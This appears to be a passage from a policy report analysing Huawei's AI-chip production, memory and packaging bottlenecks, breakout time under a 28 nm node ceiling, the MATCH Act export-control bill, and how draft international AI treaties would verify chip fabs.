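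These figures measure different things. Epoch AI's figure includes imported memory but leaves out Google's chips and those of Chinese designers other than Huawei. If Huawei makes about 80% of China's AI compute, as Epoch AI assumes elsewhere, China's total would be about 1.1 million H100 equivalents, still under 5% of Nvidia's.

### More silicon in each package

Huawei wants the Ascend 970 to be four times as fast as the 950. Epoch AI expects process improvements to raise transistor density by only about 20% over that period. The remaining factor of about 3.3 will have to come mostly from larger dies or more dies per package.

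Designers can make several small dies work almost like one large die by placing them side by side on an interposer, usually a thin piece of silicon with dense copper wiring but no transistors. At 0.14 defects per square centimetre, 57% of 400 mm² dies work, but only 33% of 800 mm² dies would. Splitting a large die in two therefore yields about 1.7 times as much working silicon from the same wafer.

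This works only if the manufacturer tests the dies before joining them. If it joined four untested dies, each with a 57% chance of working, only about one package in ten would have four good ones. Assembly also causes failures. Suppose a package has four logic dies and eight memory stacks, and each attachment succeeds 98% of the time. About 78% of packages would work, and each failure would waste up to twelve good parts.

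Apart from the gain in yield, larger packages don't give a state more computing power per wafer, because they put the same dies into fewer chips. A producer could therefore easily get around a treaty cap on packaged chips by putting twice as many dies in each package. Counting wafers or logic dies instead would avoid this.

Packaging alone will not close Huawei's gap with Nvidia, because Nvidia can also use larger packages. TSMC plans to increase the maximum package area from 5.5 times the largest printable die in 2026 to 14 times in 2028.

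### CloudMatrix 384 and its successors

Huawei's best-known attempt to make up for slow chips is the CloudMatrix 384, which links 384 Ascend 910Cs across 16 racks. Nvidia's comparable system, the GB200 NVL72, has 72 GPUs in one rack. Published estimates put the Huawei system's power draw at about 560 kilowatts and the Nvidia system's at about 145 kilowatts.

| | CloudMatrix 384 | GB200 NVL72 | Ratio |
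|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | 384 | 72 | 5.3 |
| Logic dies | 768 | 144 | 5.3 |
| 16-bit speed | 300 PFLOP/s | about 180 PFLOP/s | 1.7 |
| Memory bandwidth | about 1,230 TB/s | about 580 TB/s | 2.1 |
| Power | about 560 kW | about 145 kW | 3.9 |

Huawei gets 1.7 times the speed by using 3.9 times the power and more than four times the area of logic silicon. Each operation therefore takes about 2.3 times as much electricity. A country with plenty of electricity can supply the extra power. 财经网's *华为全联接大会2026启幕* (2026) reports that customers had deployed more than 1,000 of these 910C systems by September 2026, up from about 300 a year earlier.

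The harder task is keeping so many chips busy. In the CloudMatrix, each chip can send 400 GB a second to any other, even when all are sending at once. A Blackwell GPU can send 900 GB a second to others in its rack, but only about 100 GB a second to GPUs in other racks. Huawei's network is slower than Nvidia's within a rack, but it maintains its speed across five times as many chips.

Huawei's newer systems lack that uniformity. The Atlas 950 SuperPoD can have up to 8,192 chips, with 64 chips in a rack, 16 racks in a pod of 1,024, and eight pods joined through another layer of switches. Huawei advertises 2 TB a second per chip, which Epoch AI reads as 1 TB in each direction. A chip can send data into the network at that rate, but traffic to a distant chip may move more slowly because it shares links with other traffic.

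How much this matters depends on the model. Many large language models divide their parameters into "experts" and use only a few for each piece of text. Spreading the experts over many chips requires many small messages, which suits Huawei's network fairly well. Programs that repeatedly send large amounts of data between distant chips will spend more time waiting for data to arrive.

Xu said the full Atlas 950 would have 6.7 times the computing power of the system Nvidia planned for late 2026. But the Atlas needs 160 cabinets and 1,000 square metres of floor, while Nvidia's system is a single rack. By that figure, one Nvidia rack has the computing power of about 24 Huawei cabinets.

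Huawei has shown smaller systems than it first announced. The working Atlas 950 it exhibited in July 2026 had 1,024 chips. Xu planned an Atlas 960 system of up to 15,488 chips, but the Atlas 960E in Huawei (2026) has up to 4,096. According to the press release, new optical parts closer to the processors save more than 550 kilowatts in the 960E, about as much as an entire CloudMatrix uses.

Huawei's claims about efficiency also vary. *刚刚，华为昇腾960超节点提前登场！韬定律立功性能翻倍，剑指英伟达* (李, 2026) reports an executive's statement that Huawei's network raised the share of peak speed used in a 100,000-chip cluster from 20% to 35%, a factor of 1.75. At the same event, Huawei also cited a gain of 2.75 times from its own simulation. Even the lower figure would add more useful computing power than SMIC's density gain from N+1 to N+3, without using more wafers.

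Weak software could limit the usefulness of Huawei's chips. Epoch AI reports that the Chinese AI company DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Ascend chips, could not complete a run even with Huawei's engineers on site, and returned to Nvidia. Huawei's software is improving as more Chinese developers use it, so a treaty should not depend on this handicap lasting.

### LogicFolding

Huawei plans to stack the logic dies in its AI chips from 2030, using a technique it calls LogicFolding. Chipmakers already stack memory on processors, but LogicFolding splits a single circuit between two dies and bonds them face to face.

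Ordinary stacks connect dies with balls of solder, which are too large and far apart for this purpose. Hybrid bonding presses copper pads on one die against copper pads on the other, so designers can fit far more connections into the same area. A signal that would have crossed the die along a long wire can instead take a short connection to the other layer. Shorter wires also need fewer buffers, the small circuits that boost a signal, which saves power and space.

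Huawei reports that its first folded phone chip has 54% more transistors per square millimetre of footprint, uses 41% less power and has a 13% higher peak clock. It plans several more generations of phone chips before it applies folding to AI chips. TrendForce dates the first folded AI chip, the Ascend 990, to around 2030, while Caixin Global (2026) gives 2030 or 2031.

Two sets of density targets are in circulation, in millions of transistors per square millimetre:

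| | 2025 | 2026 | 2030 | 2031 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei's own count | 155 | 238 | 292 | 400 |
| Ahmad and Wagner's adjusted count | about 114 | – | 215 | 295 |

Both sets of figures are for the same plan. Huawei's figure for the Kirin 9030 Pro, a chip without stacking, is 155, while Ahmad and Wagner measured 113.4 for its process by the Bohr metric. Dividing Huawei's figures for 2030 and 2031 by the ratio of these two numbers, 1.37, gives 214 and 293, almost exactly the adjusted values.

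Huawei describes the 2031 target as equivalent to a 1.4 nm process. The comparison is misleading because Huawei divides the number of transistors in all the layers by the area of one layer. If SMIC stacked two complete N+3 dies, this method would give a density of about 227 million transistors per square millimetre, but the density of each die would still be 113 million and the stack would use twice as much wafer area. Ahmad and Wagner apply the same method to AMD's MI450X, a 2026 product that stacks a 2 nm-class die on a 3 nm-class one, and get 460 million.

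Two layers cannot explain the jump in 2031, because by Huawei's count two full layers of today's process reach at most 310. Ahmad and Wagner suggest the jump could come from a third layer, some use of EUV, or much finer printing with immersion scanners. A third layer would need no advance in lithography, but it would make heat and yield harder to manage.

Those problems are already serious for large dies. In an Epoch AI example, a manufacturer gets a 70% yield on a 137 mm² phone chip and stacks dies without testing them first. About half of its two-die phone-chip stacks would work, but only about 1% of stacks made with 800 mm² dies would. An AI chip also draws hundreds of watts, compared with around 10 for a phone chip, and its heat would have to escape through a second layer of working circuits.

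Nvidia is likely to stack logic before Huawei does. Its Feynman chips, expected in 2028, will reportedly stack dies made on a 1.6 nm-class process. Epoch AI calculates that this would give Nvidia nearly four times the density per footprint of that year's unstacked Ascend.

### Memory and packaging run short before wafers do

The estimated 2026 output would use little of SMIC's capacity. If a wafer yields 81 working dies and a fifth of packages fail, the 1.07 million Ascend 950s would take about 33,000 wafers, or less than three weeks' production at the 50,000 wafers a month that SemiAnalysis expected. Even with a die yield of 20%, they would take less than two months. SMIC also has to make phone chips and other companies' AI chips on these lines, but wafers are not the scarcest input.

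*Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi et al., 2025) identifies high-bandwidth memory (HBM) as the bottleneck. Chinese companies stockpiled it before US controls took effect. Design & Reuse's *China's AI Chip Ambitions Limited by HBM Memory Supply, Notes Report* puts purchases from Samsung at 11.4 million stacks, and Epoch AI puts the total at about 13 million. A 910C needs eight 16 GB stacks, so 13 million would supply about 1.6 million chips if none were wasted. Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026.

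CXMT is only beginning to replace it. SemiAnalysis forecasts that CXMT will raise the DRAM wafers it devotes to HBM from 5,000 a month at the end of 2025 to 30,000 in 2026 and 100,000 in 2028. Using only Chinese HBM, Huawei would still produce just 1% of Nvidia's computing power in 2028. Epoch AI separates the gap into two parts:

| | 2026 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia's advantage in usable HBM | 73 times | 11 times |
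| Nvidia's advantage in computing power per GB of HBM | 2.7 times | 9 times |
| Combined | about 200 times | about 100 times |

Memory accounts for most of the gap in 2026. By 2028 the slower chips matter almost as much as memory, so a node ceiling would have more effect on a country with a mature memory industry than it has on China now.

Huawei has already found a partial way around the shortage. A chip running a language model first processes the whole prompt (prefill), which takes a lot of arithmetic, and then generates the answer piece by piece (decode), which depends more on memory bandwidth. Huawei designed the 950PR for prefill and gave it cheaper memory with half the 910C's bandwidth, saving HBM for the 950DT. Xu called this memory a proprietary type of HBM, but Epoch AI thinks it is closer to phone memory, because pictures of the chip show it too far from the processor dies to be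 HBM.

Packaging is a less certain bottleneck. Fedasiuk and Torres list it with logic and memory as one of three constraints on China, and Notebookcheck describes the 910C's packaging as shoddy and prone to heat problems. Epoch AI considers packaging a Chinese strength, because companies such as JCET have assembled chips for foreign customers for decades, and the memory maker YMTC already uses hybrid bonding. Large AI packages are much harder to assemble than ordinary ones, so both views may be right.

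The equipment is also easier to buy than advanced lithography tools. Export controls do not cover most of the machines that align and bond wafers or dies. Besi, the leading maker of machines that bond individual dies to wafers, earned about 27% of its revenue from China in the first half of 2025 and 45% in the fourth quarter.

Money and design have not removed these limits. Huawei admitted in September 2026 that supply could not keep up with demand (Peddie, 2026, *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again*).

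### Whether a ceiling needs limits on memory and stacking

There is a strong case for a separate limit on high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Epoch AI estimates that half of Huawei's 2026 chips need it, and that these chips provide 57% of the computing power. A limit would have little effect on civilian products, since phones, cars and ordinary computers do not use HBM. Few companies make it, and inspectors can recognise it by its stacked dies and thousands of vertical wires. A limit would also have its greatest effect on text generation, where a node ceiling is weakest.

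But a ban would not remove the full 57%. Huawei could put the spare logic dies in more 950PR-style chips, which would still handle prefill and some other work. The ban might also fail quickly if the state left the treaty, because a memory fab could keep making suitable DRAM dies for permitted products and stack them after the exit. Epoch AI assumes five months from starting an HBM wafer to finishing an AI chip, and a state that already had the stacking equipment might need little longer. The treaty would therefore have to limit the equipment as well as the finished stacks.

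The case for banning stacked logic is weaker. Stacking saves power and lets a chip run somewhat faster, but it does not yield more transistors per wafer. Makers of flash memory and camera sensors also use hybrid bonding, so a ban on hybrid-bonding machines would affect ordinary phones. Huawei's AI chips will not use LogicFolding until about 2030.

Clear counting rules could deal with stacking at much lower cost. Inspectors would measure transistor density in each layer separately, so a stack of permitted dies would comply with the node ceiling, while any layer made on a more advanced process would breach it. Any quota on AI chips would count the area of every logic layer, so a stack of two 400 mm² dies would use 800 mm² of the quota. If inspectors instead measured logic density by footprint, as the US rule does for memory stacks, two layers made on a permitted process would count as one layer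 twice as dense.

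## Immersion scanners and the time to break out

The main weakness of a 28 nm ceiling is that it leaves fabs with the machines needed to break it. An immersion scanner prints the wiring of a 28 nm chip in one exposure, and the same scanner can make 7 nm chips if the fab exposes the critical layers several times. A treaty could take the scanners away, but fabs with only dry scanners would struggle to make 28 nm chips, so the ceiling would in effect drop to about 65 nm.

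SMIC has been testing a Chinese immersion scanner designed for 28 nm chips. Fedasiuk and Torres report that SMIC is now using it for 7 nm chips and possibly for 5 nm ones.

The time that a 28 nm ceiling adds therefore depends on the fab's other equipment, the number of scanners and the experience of the staff.

### What a 28 nm fab would have to add

A 28 nm fab already has most of the kinds of machine that a 7 nm fab uses, including immersion and dry scanners, machines that coat and develop the resist, ion implanters, plasma etchers, deposition chambers, and copper plating and polishing equipment. Many 28 nm processes also make the transistor gate with atomic layer deposition, which builds up a film one layer of atoms at a time. Fabs use the same technique to make the spacers for multipatterning.

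| Area | What a 28 nm fab has | What 7 nm requires |
|---|---|---|
| Lithography | Immersion and dry scanners | More exposures per wafer and more accurate overlay |
| Etch | Plasma etchers | More chambers, and recipes that remove one film without damaging the next |
| Deposition | Chambers for gate and wiring films | More chambers for spacers, and in some processes new metals such as cobalt |
| Metrology | Tools that measure line width and overlay | Tools that measure the shape of fins and detect pitch walk |
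| Masks | Roughly 40 to 50 for one chip | 80 or more for one chip, placed more accurately |

A fab would probably run short of etching and deposition tools before it ran short of scanners. The laboratory run of quadruple patterning described earlier took two spacer depositions and six plasma steps to pattern one layer of fins, while a layer printed in a single exposure needs one etch. A fab with the right number of etchers for 28 nm would therefore have far too few for 7 nm, even if it moved every scanner to the new process.

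The transistors would take even more work than the wiring. Transistors at 28 nm are flat, but those at 7 nm have fins, so the fab would need new recipes for etching the fins, filling the gaps between them, doping them and growing the contacts at each end. Engineers would have to adjust hundreds of steps together, because changing one film alters how the next etch behaves.

A treaty could also restrict the extra etchers and deposition chambers, but scanners remain the easiest machines to count and the hardest to replace. More companies make etchers and deposition chambers than make scanners, and James reports that Chinese toolmakers are much stronger in etch and deposition than in lithography.

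### Checking the scanner arithmetic

Fedasiuk and Torres estimate what China's recent purchases could print. ASML shipped 374 DUV machines worldwide in 2024, of which 129 were immersion scanners. Chinese companies bought 70% of the immersion scanners, a share that comes from CNAS, so they acquired about 90, worth $5 billion to $7 billion. ASML rates most of these machines at 275 to 330 wafers an hour. At the lower speed, a machine that never stopped would make

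275 × 24 × 365 ≈ 2.4 million passes a year

where one pass exposes one layer across one wafer. Ninety machines would make about 216 million passes. Dividing by the 80 lithography steps in a 7 nm chip gives 2.7 million wafers a year, in line with the "several million" that Fedasiuk and Torres report.

SMIC does not publish its 7 nm capacity. SemiAnalysis expected SMIC to reach about 50,000 advanced wafers a month by the end of 2025, or 600,000 a year. That is less than a quarter of 2.7 million, even though SMIC and its peers also had the scanners they bought before and after 2024.

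Much of the gap comes from assuming that scanners run at their rated speed. Difficult layers need more light, which slows the scanner, and machines stop for maintenance, calibration and test wafers. The 90 machines would expose enough layers for about 1.1 million wafers a year if they made 165 exposures an hour, the rate Patel and colleagues used for SMIC, and ran 70% of the time.

The rest of the gap exists because most of China's scanners are used for other work. On the same assumptions, 600,000 wafers a year would occupy about 47 scanners, roughly half the number Chinese companies bought in 2024. Fedasiuk and Torres put the whole Chinese fleet at several hundred DUV machines. Many of the immersion scanners print 28 nm logic or memory. According to CNAS, export controls keep the most advanced immersion scanners out of China but bar only certain companies from buying the less advanced ones.

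AI chips need only a small part of China's scanner fleet, as Huawei's target of 1.6 million dies for 2026 shows. If each die measures 400 mm², SMIC would have to process about 20,000 wafers at a 57% yield or 56,000 at 20%. Two scanners could expose 20,000 wafers in a year, and five could expose 56,000. Fedasiuk and Torres are therefore right that the fleet could easily print that many dies. But it also follows that scanners do not limit Huawei's production today, and that a small reduction in China's fleet would not reduce the supply of AI chips.

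The scanners that print permitted chips matter most for a treaty, because a state could switch them to 7 nm production after leaving it.

### A breakout with 90 scanners

Suppose a state has obeyed a 28 nm ceiling for several years, owns 90 immersion scanners and then withdraws. It made 7 nm chips before the treaty and has kept its records. The table gives a low and a high case. The figures are assumptions, chosen to fit the evidence from SMIC where it exists.

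| Assumption | Low case | High case |
|---|---|---|
| Scanners moved to 7 nm | 30 | 90 |
| Exposures an hour while running | 165 | 165 |
| Uptime | 60% | 85% |
| Immersion exposures per wafer | 100 | 60 |
| Yield for a 400 mm² die | 20% | 57% |
| Months to requalify the process | 24 | 9 |
| Months to process the first wafers | 4 | 3 |

In the low case, the state keeps two-thirds of its scanners making memory and chips for cars and appliances, or lacks the etchers to use more than the remaining third. This case assumes 100 exposures, which come from an 80-step process plus repeated exposures of the critical layers. The high case uses the 60 steps that Patel and colleagues estimated for SMIC's N+2. Both cases assume that immersion scanners expose every layer. A real fab would print the coarser layers on dry scanners, which would free some immersion capacity.

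The 57% yield corresponds to the 2023 estimate for N+2, and the 20% yield to a process with almost three times as many defects. Requalifying means running test wafers until the process gives consistent results. The low case allows two years, about as long as Huali expects to need to bring 7 nm to a 28 nm-class fab. The high case assumes the state kept the extra tools and most of the staff.

In the low case, the scanners can process

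30 × 165 × 8,760 hours × 0.60 / 100 ≈ 260,000 wafers a year

and in the high case

90 × 165 × 8,760 hours × 0.85 / 60 ≈ 1.8 million wafers a year

A wafer holds about 143 dies of 400 mm². If each die has the same speed per square millimetre as Nvidia's A100, six or seven dies match one H100.

| Result | Low case | High case |
|---|---|---|
| First AI dies | Month 28 | Month 12 |
| Wafers a month | 22,000 | 154,000 |
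| Working AI dies a month | 620,000 | 12.5 million |
| Working AI dies a year | 7.4 million | 150 million |
| Equivalent in H100s a year | 1.1 million | 23 million |

Even in the low case, yearly output would slightly exceed the 880,000 H100 equivalents that Epoch AI expects from Huawei in 2026. But the state would wait more than two years for its first chips, and by the end of the third year it would have made only about 5 million dies, equivalent to roughly 760,000 H100s.

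The high case would match Nvidia's estimated output for 2026, and no state could achieve it with scanners alone. A state would have to stop making every other chip that needs an immersion scanner, including memory. It would also need several times as many etchers, enough high-bandwidth memory for tens of millions of processors, and about 29 gigawatts of power for the chips alone at the A100's efficiency. Output would also take many months to reach the full rate. The high case is useful mainly as an upper limit on what 90 scanners could do.

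A realistic breakout would probably be much closer to the low case in volume. Its timing is harder to predict because it depends on how well the state had prepared. Even 12 months is three times the notice period that Finke recommends for a cap on AI training, and about as long as the official breakout estimate under the Iran deal.

### Sizing the fleet to civilian needs

A treaty could shrink both cases by limiting the number of scanners, because permitted chips need few exposures. If a 28 nm wafer takes a dozen immersion exposures, one scanner running 70% of the time at 165 exposures an hour can process about 7,000 such wafers a month. The same scanner could process only 840 to 1,400 wafers a month at 7 nm.

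A state that needed 100,000 wafers a month at 28 nm could therefore manage with 14 or 15 scanners. If it left the treaty and moved all of them to 7 nm, it would get about 12,000 to 20,000 wafers a month. That is less than the low case above, and the state would have to stop making 28 nm chips.

Memory makes this harder because DRAM fabs use immersion scanners heavily, and a large memory industry could justify dozens more. A state could also ask for spare scanners to cover breakdowns or future growth, as Iran kept centrifuges to replace machines that failed. The parties would have to agree on how many exposures each permitted product needs and update the quota as demand changed.

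Software locks can also restrict the machines without removing them. In December 2024 the United States began restricting licences for software that could unlock DUV scanners for multipatterning, according to Fedasiuk and Torres. They say Chinese engineers have reportedly kept building their own tools for making 7 nm chips on older ASML machines. A software lock might delay a breakout by some months, but a state with good engineers and full control of its scanners could eventually get around it.

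### Experienced states and newcomers

The example assumes a state that has made 7 nm chips before. A state that hadn't would take much longer, even with the same scanners. TSMC began volume production at 28 nm in late 2011 and at 7 nm in 2018. SMIC took about six years to get from its first 28 nm chips in 2015 to its first 7 nm chips in 2021, even though it could follow TSMC's example and buy most foreign equipment.

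Both companies worked through intermediate generations that a state in a hurry might skip. The state would also know from the start that multipatterning works at 7 nm and what finished chips look like under a microscope. But it would have lost access to foreign suppliers. Three to six years seems a reasonable range for its breakout time.

| | Made 7 nm chips before the treaty | Never made them |
|---|---|---|
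| Recipe | In its records, needs retuning | Must develop it or obtain it from another state |
| Staff | Some have done the work | Must learn or recruit abroad |
| Extra etch, deposition and measuring tools | Possibly in storage | Must buy or build them |
| Masks and chip designs | May still have them | Must make them |
| Time to first AI dies | About 1 to 2.5 years | About 3 to 6 years |

Experience fades, though not completely. Engineers retire or move to other industries, and a recipe tuned to one set of etch chambers will not give the same results on another. After ten years under a ceiling, an experienced state would have lost part of its advantage over a newcomer. It could slow the loss by keeping a research line running, if the treaty allowed it.

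The four places that matter most, Taiwan, South Korea, the United States and China, already make chips at 7 nm or below. A 28 nm ceiling would therefore delay a breakout least for the parties most able to attempt one. It would be better at keeping other states from making such chips, unless an experienced party shared its process recipe, as SMIC is reportedly doing with Hua Hong.

### The MATCH Act

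A bill before the US Congress would go beyond a 28 nm ceiling by cutting China off from immersion scanners. Michael Baumgartner, a Republican from Washington state, and ten co-sponsors from both parties introduced the *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act* (MATCH Act) in the House of Representatives on 2 April 2026.

The original bill covers all immersion scanners "regardless of overlay or other performance characteristics", so ASML could not avoid it by selling a less accurate model. It also lists equipment for depositing cobalt, etching at very low temperatures, and making the vertical wires in stacked memory. US officials would refuse licences to send any of these to China, Cuba, Iran, North Korea or Russia. The bill exempts existing fabs that foreign companies own and operate in those countries.

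The servicing rules are just as broad. They cover repairs, spare parts, calibration, software updates, training, remote help and "process adjustments". They apply to scanners already in China as well as new ones.

The United States would first ask the Netherlands and Japan to adopt the same controls. If they had not done so within 150 days, Washington would impose its own rules on their companies. It could claim authority over any foreign machine with "more than zero percent" controlled US content. That would remove the 25% threshold that had kept Washington from blocking the EUV sale without Dutch consent. ASML's scanners contain American parts, and Fedasiuk and Torres cite the light sources from Cymer in California.

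Congress has since weakened some of the terms:

| | Bill of April 2026 | Amendment of June 2026 | Terms reported in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Officials refuse every licence | Officials normally refuse | Restricted |
| Servicing | Officials refuse every licence | Licence required | US permission required |
| Time for allies to act | 150 days | 240 days | 150 days |
| Possible extension | 90 days | 60 days | – |

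The June terms come from the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), which Baumgartner offered for the annual defence bill. Both texts would expire after five years. An earlier revision relaxed the rules on servicing and low-temperature etching but kept the limits on immersion scanners, according to Tom's Hardware.

The House passed its defence bill by 216 votes to 212 on 22 July (Lee, 2026, *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill*), a week after Democrats had blocked the Senate's version over the war with Iran. On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, backed adding a group of chip measures to the final package, his first public support for them according to *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (Political Wire, 2026). *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) describes Scott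 as the last lawmaker whose approval the sponsors needed. As of 5 December, the MATCH Act was not yet law and neither chamber had voted on the final text.

### The objections of ASML and the Netherlands

China provides about 20% of ASML's revenue this year, and up to $9 billion in sales is at risk, according to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026). 快科技's *美拟收紧对华芯片设备出口 荷兰国会力挺ASML* (2026) reports that ASML has called the MATCH Act a bad idea that would speed up China's development of its own equipment.

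The Dutch government objects mainly to the United States making rules for a Dutch company. The trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, told parliament on 26 November that the bill went "far, far too far" and that the Netherlands "will not be dictated to" (Quell, 2026, *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales*). The prime minister, Rob Jetten, called the bill "disproportionate and unacceptable" and planned to raise it with President Trump at the G20 summit in Miami (Faisal, 2026, *Dutch PM to Press Trump on MATCH Act*). He then announced a direct appeal to Congress (The Hague Insider, 2026, *Dutch Prime Minister Jetten takes fight over MATCH Act and ASML*).

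China objects too, and in July it denounced the plan to put the bill and two other chip measures into the defence package as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

These reactions suggest that a treaty limit on immersion scanners would meet more resistance than one on EUV. The Dutch government agreed to withhold EUV machines from China when ASML had only one order there. Immersion scanners are an established business, and their buyers include fabs that make ordinary chips. A treaty signed by both China and the Netherlands would at least avoid the complaint that foreign governments were dictating terms, but someone would still have to compensate ASML or persuade it to accept the loss.

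Announcing the limit in advance would also encourage stockpiling. The United States, the Netherlands and Japan reached an informal deal on chipmaking tools in January 2023, but the Dutch did not extend their controls to less advanced immersion scanners until September 2024. Fedasiuk and Torres report that Chinese chipmakers bought many machines in the meantime. According to CNAS, Chinese companies spent $38 billion with the five largest foreign toolmakers in 2024, 66% more than in 2022. To cap the number of scanners, negotiators would have to choose a counting date early, perhaps before the talks became public.

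### Servicing as a brake on breakout

Supporters of tighter controls want to end both sales of new scanners to China and servicing of the ones it already has. An immersion scanner can last up to 30 years with proper care. CNAS cites one industry expert who says that ASML has to maintain its machines about every six months. It argues that ending this maintenance would significantly degrade China's fleet within a year. FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that backs the MATCH Act, says only that the bill could make Huawei's existing fleet obsolete "within a few years".

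There is little evidence for the shorter estimate, and both groups favour tighter controls. Chinese fabs could train their own technicians, hire former ASML staff and strip old machines for parts. Scanners would probably lose accuracy gradually and break down more often, rather than stop all at once.

Even a gradual decline would affect 7 nm production first. A cut mask has to land within a few nanometres of lines the fab has already made, while a layer printed in one exposure at 28 nm tolerates larger errors. A poorly maintained scanner could therefore keep making permitted chips after it could no longer make advanced ones.

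This gives the other parties a way to respond to a breakout. If they stopped servicing a state's scanners on the day it withdrew, the machines in the example above would go 12 to 28 months without ASML's help before the first AI dies appeared. If CNAS is right, the fleet would be in poor condition by then. The state might never reach the low case's 60% uptime or 20% yield, and requalification would take longer because the machines would be changing while engineers were tuning the process.

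The response would work only against a state that depended on foreign suppliers. It would have no effect on the Netherlands and little on its close allies. A state planning to leave could also stockpile spare parts, so the treaty would need to limit those too. The December version of the MATCH Act, which requires US permission for each service visit, is closer to what a treaty would need than an outright ban is, since ordinary maintenance could continue until a state broke the rules.

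### China's own immersion scanners

The Chinese competition that ASML warned controls would encourage has already begun to appear. Li (2026), in *China's first home-grown immersion DUV production reveals real test beyond prototypes*, reported in July that China had begun producing its own immersion scanners. ChinaTechNews.com's *'Mid-2030s at the earliest'* (2026), drawing on a report by The Information, says a state-backed company in Shanghai is making them and that SMIC, Hua Hong and the memory maker CXMT will receive the first machines.

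The Chinese company expects to make only about five scanners in 2026 and 20 in 2027, while ASML expects to ship 130 in 2026. ASML also plans to raise its capacity by 30% in 2027. That increase, about 39 machines, would be almost twice the Chinese company's expected output that year.

The Chinese machines perform worse and are less reliable than ASML's, and a fab can take months to qualify one on a working production line. Some critical parts still come from Japan, and supplier delays have limited production this year. A month before the news, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, had predicted that China would not make immersion scanners on a commercial scale until the mid-2030s. Five machines a year could still fit that forecast, but 20 next year would suggest that the predicted date is too late.

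CNAS rejects ASML's argument because China has been trying to make its own chip equipment for more than a decade and will continue whatever the United States does. The timing supports this, since Chinese production began while fabs such as CXMT's could still buy many of ASML's scanners. But if SMIC and Hua Hong could no longer buy or maintain foreign machines, they would have to use Chinese ones despite their faults, and Chinese toolmakers would learn from the experience. Controls could therefore help those toolmakers even while slowing Chinese chipmaking in the short term.

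Even a few poor scanners would matter under a treaty. If production goes to plan, China would have about 25 domestically made scanners by the end of 2027. If each had half the output of a scanner in the low case above, together they could process about 9,000 wafers a month at 7 nm. At a 20% yield, that is enough for 3 million working dies a year, nearly twice Huawei's 2026 target of 1.6 million. The calculation assumes the machines are accurate enough for multipatterning, which SMIC's tests have not yet shown in mass production.

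Domestic scanners would also weaken the threat to withdraw servicing, because the state's own engineers could maintain them. A treaty that capped the number of scanners would therefore have to cover the factories that make them and the supply of lenses, lasers and wafer stages. The June version of the MATCH Act takes a step toward this by directing US agencies to consider controls on light sources, optics and lasers. As long as China needs Japanese parts, a limit on those parts could hold down the number of scanners it builds. Once China can make all the parts itself, inspectors would have to count the scanners as they left the factory, much as the IAEA monitored Iran's production of centrifuge rotors.

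## Draft AI treaties and how inspectors could check a ceiling

Existing draft AI treaties regulate fabs mainly by tracking the chips that leave them. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher and colleagues, November 2025), one of the fullest drafts, would let fabs keep making AI chips. A technical body, overseen by a council of the United States and China, would monitor production from the first logic and memory wafers through testing, packaging and assembly, until the chips were installed in registered data centres. Any plant that the body could not track would have to stop making AI chips until the body could track it.

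The draft is stricter about equipment than about chips. Members could normally sell AI chips to each other, but a sale of AI-chipmaking equipment would need the consent of both the United States and China, which would have to weigh the risk of the buyer diverting the equipment or leaving the agreement. The commentary on the related treaty in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* explains the concern that a country could build up its fabs as a member and then withdraw. The consent rule would let each government veto the other country's purchases. The United States could keep EUV machines out of China, and China could block ASML's deliveries to Intel.

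The rule still lets members trade equipment for making advanced chips that are not AI chips, so a company could buy an immersion scanner to make car chips and later use it for AI processors. Fedasiuk and Torres report that Chinese companies are already starting to make near-frontier chips on older lithography machines.

The draft defines "advanced computer chips" as those made at the 28 nm process node or better, as does *Article II* of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies. Members could still make such chips, but the definition determines which chips and equipment they may not freely sell to outsiders. It relies on the node's name and gives no measured dimension.

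The restrictions on research come closer to a ceiling. *Article VIII* of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* and the draft by Scher and colleagues both restrict advances in making AI chips, and officials would decide which research to monitor and which to ban. The draft by Scher and colleagues covers only work that would materially advance superintelligence or undermine verification. They worry that new ways of making chips could escape monitoring, and that more efficient chips would make data centres easier to hide.

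A full ban on such research would freeze chipmaking at its current level, but neither text makes clear whose level counts. If "advancement" means progress beyond the best fab in the world, SMIC could keep working towards TSMC's 2 nm process. If it means progress beyond what each fab can already do, China would stay several generations behind and would have good reason to refuse the ban.

### How often the proposals cover fabs

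Koopmanschap and Barten found that six of the eight proposals they reviewed track chip production. Their review lists no node ceiling. Only the draft by Scher and colleagues and *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) control exports of fab equipment, and the same two cap the number of chips.

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024), *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), and Scher and Thiergart's *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2024) all include fab inspections. Al Ramiah and colleagues also call for on-site inspections of fabs and surprise audits of their production records, so the total is probably higher than three.

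Al Ramiah and colleagues come closest to limiting chip quality. They would set quotas for "high-performance AI chips", defined by measures such as memory bandwidth and computing power per unit of area. A fab could still use its newest process for all other chips.

### Tracking, quotas, halts and ceilings

The case for tracking chips depends on how few companies make them. Scher and colleagues estimate that TSMC makes around 90% of the most advanced logic chips, and think only two or three plants support the 5 nm-class process used for most AI chips. Inspectors can identify AI chips by their high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and matrix circuits, so phone chip production could continue almost undisturbed. Koopmanschap and Barten judge that tracking would work today, because governments could halt the few plants involved if it failed. They also expect it to keep working as AI needs less computing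 power, because inspectors follow each chip individually.

As long as chip tracking worked, a ceiling would do little except make hidden data centres easier to find. Koopmanschap and Barten report that satellites can reliably detect sites above about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100s, unless the owner makes an effort to hide them. Chips made at 28 nm need four to seven times as much power for the same work, so a 10-megawatt site full of them would match only about 1,500 to 2,300 H100s. A site filled with stockpiled H100s would be as hard to find as before. The ceiling would also give inspectors at least 12 times as many chips to track for the same computing power. Consumers would lose modern phones and laptops.

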